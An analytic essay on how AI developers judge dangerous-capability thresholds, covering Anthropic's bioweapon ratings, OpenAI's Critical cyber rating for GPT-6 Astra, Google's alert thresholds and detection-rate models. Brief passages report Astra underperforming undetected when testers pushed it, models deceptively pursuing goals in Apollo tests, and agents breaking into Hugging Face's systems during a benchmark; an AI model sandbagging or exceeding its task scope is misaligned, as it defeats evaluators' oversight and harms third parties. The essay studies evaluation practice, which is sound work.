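The new policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose skills are now the main barrier to creating new weapons of this kind, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy one without recruiting such a specialist.

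Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 applies both thresholds to a single underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners.

Anthropic said it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It no longer tried to show that the model had crossed a line. On the automated virology tasks, where a score above 80% was now "notable", Mythos 5 scored 77% and 91%. The 77% was lower than the scores of two earlier models, apparently because Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that the rubric rewarded. A strict cutoff on that task would have flagged the two older models but not Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model.

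The decision on CB-2 was harder. The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

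This result is suggestive, but it comes from only six teams. If they were all equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. All the teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Mythos 5 did better than earlier models at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, even when its training data for the task was misleading. Several experts who tested it on weapons problems said it did work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do.

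Against this, Anthropic cited two main weaknesses. The model rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new, and its strategic judgment was poor. It kept pursuing plans after finding flaws in them, and it underestimated how errors build up over a long project. In a trial where five teams planned catastrophic attacks, every plan had critical gaps. The company also expected models to be less useful in real research than in short, well-defined tests.

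Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it, and said this judgment was "much less clear" than for earlier models. It still gave Fable 5 the ASL-3 filters against known weapons, along with new classifiers for advanced biology that pass many questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It planned to give vetted researchers access to the full biological capabilities.

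Harmless questions can also trigger these precautions. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions that set off the switch as sometimes comically broad. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, such errors are hard to avoid partly because harmful and useful research can look alike. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, from toxic components of snake venom.

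Adopting a safeguard also doesn't guarantee that it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August 2026 that the filters had been off for the contractor chats for eleven months.

### One missing step

Soon after the system card appeared, a critic argued that thresholds like CB-2 are biased towards negative results because they describe an end state. A company can conclude that a model has crossed CB-2 only if it has evidence that the model could help a team all the way from design to deployment, but one step where the model is weak or the evidence is uncertain is enough to conclude that it hasn't. No company can ethically test the whole process, so the evidence that a model has crossed the threshold will always have gaps, and the bias can arise even if everyone is honest.

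Suppose that a weapon requires eight steps, that a model can help enough with all of them, and that testers have a 90% chance of recognising this at each step. If their errors are independent and a positive result requires all eight, the testers will recognise the danger only 43% of the time (0.9<sup>8</sup>). To catch 90% of such models, they would need about a 98.7% chance at every step. They would miss fewer models if their errors tended to occur together, but more if the process had more steps.

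A missing step can still justify a negative result, because an attacker who can't produce an agent has no weapon, however good the rest of the plan is. But this depends on whether the people using the model could supply the missing piece themselves. A well-resourced team might have the strategic judgment that Mythos 5 lacked, and Anthropic expected better prompting and software to reduce some of the model's other faults, such as invented citations.

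The wording of the threshold determines how much these gaps matter. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 previously focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer version requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it made a negative result easier to defend. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which would be difficult to reconcile with a negative result under the older wording. The change had already appeared in the system card for Opus 4.8, published less than two weeks before the one for Mythos 5.

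Anthropic's earlier decisions suggest that the bias depends on how the company treats incomplete evidence. In the Sonnet 3.7 trial, no participant produced a convincing plan without critical failures, and Anthropic cited this as a reason to keep the model at ASL-2. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial also had critical failures, but Anthropic assigned that model to ASL-3. The threshold still described an end state, but this time the company wasn't confident that the model was far enough below it. Applying the "sufficiently far below" rule to CB-2 would reverse the burden of proof without new thresholds. But almost every new model might then count as positive, as has already happened with CB-1.

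### Warning levels or judgment?

The critic proposed keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them. Each level would cover a particular bottleneck and be defined by something a company can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model or how much an expert has to correct. The company would commit in advance to the safeguards each level requires. Partial evidence would then be enough to trigger action, and outsiders could check whether the company had kept its commitments.

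The Mythos 5 results roughly show how this might work. By the graders' average estimate, the rice teams did 72.5 days' work in two days, about 36 times as fast as without AI. That speedup would have set off any plausible trigger based on time. A trigger based on expert correction might not have gone off, because reviewers repeatedly had to make the model revise or withdraw its plans. The company would still have to decide in advance whether one warning was enough. One warning should probably be enough, at least for safeguards that the company can later relax, because tests easily miss abilities.

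The best argument for leaving the decision to judgment is that tests go out of date faster than companies can replace them. Sonnet 3.7 was already above the expert score on the image questions, so a company would learn nothing about its newer models from a warning level at 22.1%. Mechanical rules can also give the wrong result, as with the 77% for Mythos 5, and the number for each warning level could be as hard to justify as 2.8 was. Using judgment, Anthropic applied strong protections to both Opus 4 and Mythos 5, even though it had not concluded that either model had crossed the threshold in question.

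The weakness of this approach is that the company judging the evidence also wants to release the model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects Anthropic to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold has technically been crossed, but also to find a way around a threshold if crossing it seems harmless. He would still prefer companies to keep to their thresholds even then, because people in a hurry to release a model are likely to find reasons why a result shouldn't count.

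Outside checks are also limited. Anthropic again judged a later version, Mythos 5.1, to be CB-1 but not CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with that conclusion on the public evidence, but warned that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times the resources given to the model, which could have made the model look weaker than it was. They found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to check its chemical and biological assessment.

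An error in one judgment can also affect the next. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 places the model below CB-2 and rates its chemical and biological risk as no greater than that of Mythos 5. If the earlier negative judgment on Mythos 5 was wrong, this comparison offers little reassurance about Opus 5.

A company can combine warning levels with judgment if it uses judgment to add safeguards but not to cancel a warning. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have used the 77% to clear Mythos 5, but it could have added the new classifiers because of the rice exercise. The company would need a way to retire a warning level once its test stopped being informative, and it should retire the level before seeing the next model's score. The rule would have changed little for Mythos 5, since Anthropic applied the classifiers anyway. It would matter more for a future model whose safeguards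 were expensive or not yet ready.

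## OpenAI's Astra: a cyber test at its ceiling

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4 without deciding that the model had crossed a threshold. In early August 2026 OpenAI was similarly unsure about a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Less than four weeks later it concluded that Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework and one it had never assigned to a model before. The evidence included a perfect score on a hacking test, but that was one of the weaker reasons for the decision.

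### "Not ruled out" and "met"

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical cybersecurity threshold, and a model needs to meet only one of them:

- Without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a general goal, the model can devise a new kind of cyberattack and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets.

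A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about and so has had no days to fix. An *exploit* is a working method of attacking software through a flaw. A hardened system has extra protections against such attacks.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It based this judgment on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It then tightened security around the model, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and paused any work with it that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, and released the model two days later.

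A year earlier, in July 2025, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for its users. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the capability required to reach the High threshold. OpenAI still treated the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution and turned on the corresponding safeguards.

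"Met" is a claim about the model itself, and a much stronger one than "not ruled out," which describes the evidence and can apply to a model that is probably harmless but hard to test as well as to one that is probably dangerous. On a test with two cutoffs, a model in the gray zone between them is not ruled out, while a score above the rule-in cutoff supports the claim that the model has met the threshold. That claim can still be wrong. With cutoffs of 44 and 56 on the invented model test, about 57% of the models above the gray zone are dangerous, compared with about 10% of those in it.

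If a company applies strong safeguards in both cases, the distinction has little immediate effect on users. It matters more later, because a company that acted as a precaution can relax its safeguards if a better test shows that the model is harmless, while one that has seen the dangerous ability needs some other reason. Having seen the ability is also more likely to help a company persuade governments and competitors, as Anthropic had hoped its own thresholds would, because a working attack on a real system is hard to dismiss.

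### A perfect score

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the faulty source code, a short description of the problem and the patch that fixed it. An automatic grader looks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A model that reaches the final stage in any of five attempts gets full credit for the flaw. Otherwise, its score is the share of the 16 signs it showed across the five attempts.

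Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model for cybersecurity, scored 78.5%.

OpenAI suspected that *contamination*, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data, had inflated the result. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so Astra may have been trained on descriptions of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and used it to run its own code.

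Contamination tends to cause false positives, because a model can get a high score from memory without the skill being tested. Attacks a model has memorised could still work against computers that lack the latest updates. But the first Critical condition concerns unknown flaws, and a model can't have memorised attacks on those. Even an uncontaminated ExploitBench would cover only part of that condition, because the model is given a description of the flaw and its patch and doesn't have to find the flaw itself.

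### Why no cutoff works at the ceiling

A test is *saturated* when the strongest models score at or near its maximum. To see how this affects a cutoff, suppose the invented model test has a maximum score, and every model good enough to exceed it gets that score. The developer can't set a cutoff above the maximum, so the strictest rule is to flag only the models that reach it. The table applies this rule to 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous.

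| Highest possible score | Dangerous models with top marks (of 100) | Harmless models with top marks (of 900) | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| 50 | 84 | 143 | 37% |
| 40 | 98 | 450 | 18% |
| 30 | 100 | 757 | 12% |
| 20 | 100 | 880 | 10% |

With a maximum of 20, a model with the top score still has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test. A lower cutoff would only flag additional harmless models. In practice, models improve while the maximum stays fixed, which has the same effect. Once models that can break into hardened systems and models that can't both score 100%, no cutoff can separate them.

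A developer can still use a saturated test to clear weak models. When the maximum score is 30, about 143 harmless models score below it, and almost no dangerous ones do. OpenAI could therefore keep using ExploitBench to check small, cheap models, but it would learn little about its most capable model, which is usually the one it is least sure about.

OpenAI had already retired two tests used for the High cybersecurity threshold, a set of hacking puzzles and the CVE-Bench benchmark, because models had saturated them. A faulty grader can also create a ceiling below 100%. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in browser engines, OpenAI discovered that the public grader couldn't reliably identify which part of the code had caused a failure. That limited the score a model could reach, so OpenAI added an AI agent to check the cause. Such a ceiling is easy to miss because scores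 that level off at 85% look like a limit on the models' ability.

### Twenty recent flaws

To reduce contamination, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. It also ran several other tests.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 older flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
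| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws, with no partial credit | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |

Astra scored about 1.3 times as high as Sol on the original ExploitBench and seven times as high on the recent flaws. The second comparison is more useful than the drop in Astra's score from 100% on the original test to 39% on the new set, because both models faced the same tasks and scoring. Astra's drop doesn't show how much it had relied on memory, since the original test gives credit for partial progress, while the new set's results count only attacks that ran the attacker's code.

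Twenty flaws are a small sample, though. Under the least favourable assumption, that Astra either always or never manages to exploit a given flaw, a 95% interval for its score runs from about 18% to 60%. Astra's lead over Sol is too large to put down to luck, but a cutoff at 30% or 50% would fall well within the interval. Astra also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks, which matters more than the score because the first Critical condition is about finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

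The new set will soon have the same problem as the old one, because later models' training data may include descriptions of its flaws. OpenAI will need fresh flaws for each new generation and will have to rerun an older model on them to see how much has changed, as it did with Sol. Private material lasts longer but doesn't prevent saturation. SRE-Bench uses 19 programs written privately to avoid contamination, and Astra still solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts.

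In biology, OpenAI has built tests from unpublished laboratory results and given them provisional cutoffs. One test asks a model to predict how small changes to a protein affect its function, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI set the cutoff for the Critical level at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra's best score was 0.40. The company listed no such cutoffs beside its cybersecurity results. Outsiders can therefore see how far Astra was from the Critical cutoff in biology, but not what cybersecurity score would have kept it below Critical.

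### Expert work as a reference standard

OpenAI also asked Astra to attack real software. The targets were a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and hardened against attack. Astra had their source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (additional AI agents that work on parts of a task). OpenAI's own security experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work.

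Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which it did in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find previously unknown flaws and use one to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

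The missing protections show why expert review was useful. An automatic grader that checked only whether the attack worked would have counted the first attempt as a success against a hardened browser.

These assessments are closer to a reference standard than any of the benchmarks, because the experts could watch the model do much of what the threshold describes rather than judge whether a score of 39% on one task implied a dangerous ability in another. A verified attack on the official release of a browser is very strong evidence that the model can attack hardened software. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, since the experts may have chosen an unusually difficult target or stopped too soon. A negative prostate biopsy has the same weakness. A model that recognises a test or underperforms on purpose also produces false negatives, which no cutoff can correct. OpenAI's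 *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to.

Two targets are limited evidence for a claim about "many" hardened systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside security company Irregular, covers a wider range. Irregular gave the models 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34.

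| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions of difficulty weren't very accurate. Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on the first three groups. A cutoff such as "solves half of the Hard challenges" would therefore be less meaningful than it sounds. The Elite challenges couldn't separate the models because neither solved any. There were only seven, so a model that could solve 35% of such challenges would still fail all of them about one time in twenty.

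Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra's browser attack, for example, worked with an important layer of protection switched off. The two companies used different targets and gave the model different resources, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding. OpenAI allowed web searches, while Irregular gave the model no access to the public internet.

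One verified success is enough to show that such attacks are possible, so OpenAI's result should count for more on that question. Irregular's failures suggest that Astra can't yet do this reliably against every target. Whether it can do so against "many" systems is a judgement, which OpenAI made about its own model. The company had a commercial reason to prefer a negative result, which makes its positive one more credible, although a reputation for dangerous skill can also be good publicity.

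### The UK institute's simulated network

In December, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published evidence that bears more directly on the second condition, which concerns complete attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was the hardest the institute had built. The institute's earlier networks contained a weak route planted for models to find, but this one did not, and its designers had followed many standard security practices.

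The institute tested Astra, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra (which OpenAI also rates as Critical), and the older Sol. Constantin (2026) reports the median times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
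| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's title refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen on its networks before. Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

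Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for and responding to intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks, although that gave the models fewer ways in. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they began in roughly the position of an attacker who had already gained a foothold.

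The institute said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating, in particular the condition about carrying out a new attack from start to finish. The results are good evidence that the models can plan and complete a long attack once inside a well-protected network. They are weaker evidence that the models can break in, because the setup error may have let them skip part of that stage. The institute plans to test the two stages separately in the next version.

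Because there were no human defenders, the test also didn't show whether the models could avoid detection. Irregular had found almost no progress on evasion tasks, where Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts and Sol in 51%. A company with an alert security team might therefore stop an attack that succeeded on Zero Energy. But the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do more than this network required.

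Zero Energy took five months to build, and the Astra models saturated it the first time the institute used it, so their success rates can't show which is better. Twelve successes in 12 runs don't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty. The times and costs are more informative, since the newer model took roughly 40% as much time and money.

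After models have reached 100%, a developer could set a cutoff on time or cost. For instance, it could require stronger safeguards once a model can take over such a network for less than $200. However, a price cut would make the model look more dangerous without any change in its ability. That might be right if the concern is how many people can afford an attack, but it would be misleading as a measure of skill. The developer could instead count the words or word fragments the model processes, since that number doesn't depend on prices.

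### What the positive result cost

OpenAI reported that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. The release came 27 days after the August announcement, but the classification didn't cause every delay in that period. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. The published timeline doesn't show how much sooner Astra would have come out without the Critical classification.

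Most users could get Astra within days of its release, but not with all of its abilities. At launch, it reviewed code for flaws and helped fix them but refused more advanced tasks, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real. Security professionals often need to write such exploits to find out which flaws are urgent. OpenAI first offered the advanced abilities to a small group of testers and planned to expand access through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders.

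OpenAI warned that its monitoring could also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user might have to review an action before the model continued, while a task running through the company's programming interface would stop. OpenAI expected this to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". The monitoring also required significant computing power.

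Even if Astra's Critical rating were correct, its safeguards would block some defenders who ask for help with legitimate work. OpenAI can reduce these mistaken refusals by vetting defenders and giving them wider access, without changing Astra's classification. This is especially important in cybersecurity, because a defender who can't use the model may leave open a flaw that an attacker later finds.

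The September finding itself probably caused little extra delay. OpenAI had started strengthening Astra's safeguards when it could not rule the threshold out, so it could announce in one statement that Astra met the threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. As with Anthropic's early work on its ASL-3 safeguards, this preparation made it easier to decide between "not ruled out" and "met", because OpenAI had already done most of the work that "met" would require. A company with months of safety work still ahead would have a stronger reason to find the evidence inconclusive.

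## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds: setting the cutoff low on purpose

OpenAI had time to strengthen Astra's safeguards because it became suspicious of the model weeks before it reached a verdict. Google DeepMind tries to gain similar time by setting its test cutoff below the level it considers dangerous. It intends a model that scores just above the cutoff to count as positive, even though the model probably isn't dangerous yet.

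### An alarm below the critical level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main capability thresholds *critical capability levels*. To define one, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities the model would need. For example, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

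An *alert threshold* is a cutoff set below one of these levels. Google designs it to show when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. It bases the threshold on test scores, expert judgements and other evidence.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how far the model still is from the critical level, consulting inside and outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on stronger safeguards, such as tighter security for the model's weights. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead, which would normally mean raising it.

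In April 2026 Google added *tracked capability levels*, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. Like the critical levels, these are capability thresholds stated in words, but Google defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels. The tracked levels resemble the warning levels that Anthropic's critic proposed, but the critic wanted to tie each one to something a company can measure.

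### The models that set it off

In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold for helping human attackers carry out cyberattacks. It reached neither of the two critical levels Google tested it against, one for helping human attackers and one for acting autonomously, according to Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer before answering, reached the alert threshold for chemical and biological risk.

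Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. According to Google's model card for the newer model, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, it has stronger cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro but still doesn't reach the critical level. ConductAtlas adds that Google ran extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro because Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold, and that safeguards remained in place for both cyber and CBRN risks.

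By the medical definition, the alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro was a false positive, since the model lacked the ability that the critical level describes. The alert is harder to judge as a forecast. Google warned that a model might soon reach the critical level, and the next two generations didn't, but that doesn't prove the warning was wrong, just as a dry day doesn't prove that a 30% chance of rain was wrong. After three models that set off the alert without reaching the critical level, another alert gives Google very little new information. Google needs to know how far each model has moved from the alert threshold towards the critical level, which a single cutoff can't measure.

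Google released its next leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, more cautiously. On September 30, 2026, it said it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that the first users were a small group of cybersecurity partners. Google's framework allows a limited release to trusted testers without a full assessment if its own reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable.

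Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. It assesses Argon separately against the critical and tracked levels for CBRN weapons. It also covers outside testing and the possibility that the model recognised a test or underperformed on purpose. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

On November 10, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release of another model in the family, six weeks after Argon first appeared. When releases are this close together, it matters a lot what triggers a new assessment. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release. A later version gets another full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google uses lighter tests to help decide this.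 Because a model that reaches no critical or tracked level counts as acceptable for release, a mistake in the lighter tests can do as much damage as a false negative in the full assessment.

### How wide the margin has to be

The distance between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety margin. It has to allow for gains from continued training between tests, better elicitation methods that users find after release, and the error in any single score.

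When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the framework, it planned to test models often enough to have warning before one reached a critical level. The first version measured this margin in *effective compute*, roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. The forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* describes a margin of at least six times the effective compute, with new tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *FSF Technical Report* estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

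A company can plan around such a margin because it knows roughly how much computing power its next model will use. But the same sixfold increase in computing power might add 3 points to one test score and 15 to another. Under the 2026 version, which relies more on judgement, Google may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if fast progress makes the buffer inadequate. Outsiders can't check the buffer without knowing its size, which a company can publish, as Google did with its sixfold figure in 2024.

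Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70 on a hypothetical test. Scores rise by 2 points a month and the developer tests every three months, so the model can gain 6 points between tests. Better elicitation after release adds another 5. The alert threshold must therefore be 59 or lower, at least 11 points below the dangerous level, before any allowance for measurement error.

With the cutoff at 59, a model that scores 58 in January tests negative. By April it scores 64, or 69 with its users' better methods, which is just short of dangerous. With a cutoff of 65, a model that scores 64 in January would also test negative, but by April it would score 75 with its users' methods.

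Measurement error can go in either direction. If scores have a standard error of 2 points, a model whose true score is 59 will test below 59 half the time. Lowering the cutoff by another 1.64 × 2, or about 3.3 points, would catch 95% of such models. The other two allowances are uncertain as well. If the gain between tests has a standard deviation of 2 points, the gain from elicitation has one of 3, and all the errors are independent, the margin becomes

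11 + 1.64 × √(2² + 3² + 2²) ≈ 18 points.

That puts the alert threshold at about 52. Making a separate 95% allowance for each source of error would widen the margin to more than 22 points, which is unnecessary because the three errors are unlikely to all be large at once. The table uses the same errors but varies the pace of progress and the time between tests.

| Points gained per month | Months between tests | Expected gains | Margin including errors | Alert threshold |
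|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 56 |
| 2 | 3 | 11 | 18 | 52 |
| 2 | 6 | 17 | 24 | 46 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 17 | 24 | 46 |

A developer whose models start improving twice as fast can keep the same margin by testing twice as often. If it keeps the same schedule and cutoff, the margin becomes too small even though no one decided to take more risk.

These margins only ensure that the alert comes by the time the model becomes dangerous. In the worst case they cover, a model just below the alert threshold in January reaches the dangerous level as the April test begins, and the developer has no time to prepare. If stronger safeguards take two months to build, the margin needs another 4 points. Otherwise the developer has to pause development and keep the model away from users until the safeguards are ready.

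How much Google allows for elicitation depends on who will use the model. Google acknowledges that other people may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability, and that its tests should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into that than Google does.

### A mathematical model of missed warnings

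Unlike the invented test, real tests may not always respond when a model improves. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) worked out what happens when tests miss some of the danger. They place danger on a single scale and assume that tests can be ordered by the severity of the danger they detect. They also assume no false positives, so a test for more danger than the system poses always comes out negative. Their estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test detects, which can be too low but never too high.

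Bova and colleagues represent the quality of the tests with a function *r*(*y*), which they call *test sensitivity*. It gives the chance of a detection per unit of danger around level *y*, provided that no test has detected anything higher. Because it is a rate, it can be greater than 1, unlike the sensitivity of a medical test.

Suppose that a system's true danger *D* is above the capability threshold *T*. To find the chance that the tests miss this, divide the range from *T* to *D* into thin slices. In a slice of width d*u*, the tests detect nothing with probability 1 − *r*(*u*) d*u*. Multiplying these probabilities together gives

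chance of missing the crossing = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *T* to *D*.

If the rate is a constant *k*, this is e<sup>−*k*(*D* − *T*)</sup>. The chance of a miss shrinks as the system moves further past the threshold, and it shrinks faster with better tests.

In the researchers' illustrations, danger runs from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and rises by one unit per period. They show results for a rate of 2 for good tests and 0.5 for weaker ones. They then cut both rates to 0.1 for danger levels above 6, as if nobody had funded harder tests.

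| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when someone does |
|---|---|---|
| Good throughout | Almost zero | 0.5 periods |
| Weaker throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| Good up to 6, almost none above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| Weaker up to 6, almost none above | 40% | 1.3 periods |

The delays in the last two rows look reassuring only because they leave out the crossings that nobody ever detects.

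Bova and colleagues identify two kinds of failure in these simulations. One is a growing bias, in which the estimate of danger falls further behind the truth. With a constant rate of testing, the gap settles at about 1/*k*, or two units for the weaker tests. But if testing becomes sparser above a certain level, the estimate hardly moves while systems keep getting more dangerous. The other is a long delay in detecting that a system has crossed the threshold, which happens when developers test thoroughly below the threshold but not above it.

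Testing only for extreme danger doesn't solve the problem. Swapping the two rates, so that there was little testing below 6 and much more above it, increased the average delay by about one period. Developers also had a poor estimate of the danger as systems approached the threshold, so they might not have prepared for it.

Competition can make both failures worse. In one simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back under market pressure. The estimates become more accurate until the systems' capabilities exceed what the early tests can measure, and then the bias jumps just past the threshold. The researchers consider this pattern especially dangerous because the early success could convince people that they understand the risk.

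By the same formula, a 95% chance that the alert has gone off by the time a system reaches the critical level requires a safety margin of ln(20)/*k*, or about 3/*k*. That is 1.5 units with the good tests and 6 units with the weaker ones. The critical level in the example is only 5 units above zero, so no alert threshold on the scale would be low enough for the weaker tests, and a developer would need better ones.

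An alert threshold could even make the second failure more likely if a developer concentrates its tests around the threshold. Google's recent models have already crossed the cyber alert threshold, so the most useful tests now are those that distinguish a model just above it from one at or beyond the critical level. Bova and colleagues sensibly recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests for much more severe abilities.

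They assume, for simplicity, that a test gives the same answer when developers repeat it on a more advanced system, so if the tests miss a danger at one level, they keep missing it. That is fairly realistic for tests with shared blind spots, the kind Pollanen warned about. They also assume that there are no false positives, which is less realistic and means the model can't show how many false alarms a low alert threshold would cause.

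### The missing set of dangerous models

The detection rates in these simulations are invented. Bova and colleagues looked at two sets of real evaluations but couldn't yet work out the rates from them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had recorded the percentage of responses in which a model deceptively pursued a goal of its own. METR, another testing organisation, had recorded how often OpenAI's o1 passed tasks from 50 families. Both figures describe what a model did on a test, not the chance that the test would catch a model that had the dangerous ability.

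Doctors measure that chance by testing people they know to be ill, such as the 255 people with amyloid in the main Lumipulse study. AI developers have no set of models known to be dangerous, which is the largest gap in the comparison with medicine. They can only calculate sensitivity from assumptions, as in the simulations.

The gap would be hard to close even if dangerous models were easier to identify. If every dangerous model it tested came back positive, a developer would still need 59 of them to be 95% confident that the test's sensitivity was at least 95%, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. With five, the sensitivity could still be as low as 55%. Developers fully test only a handful of models a year, and models from the same company are so similar that five of them provide less evidence than five unrelated patients.

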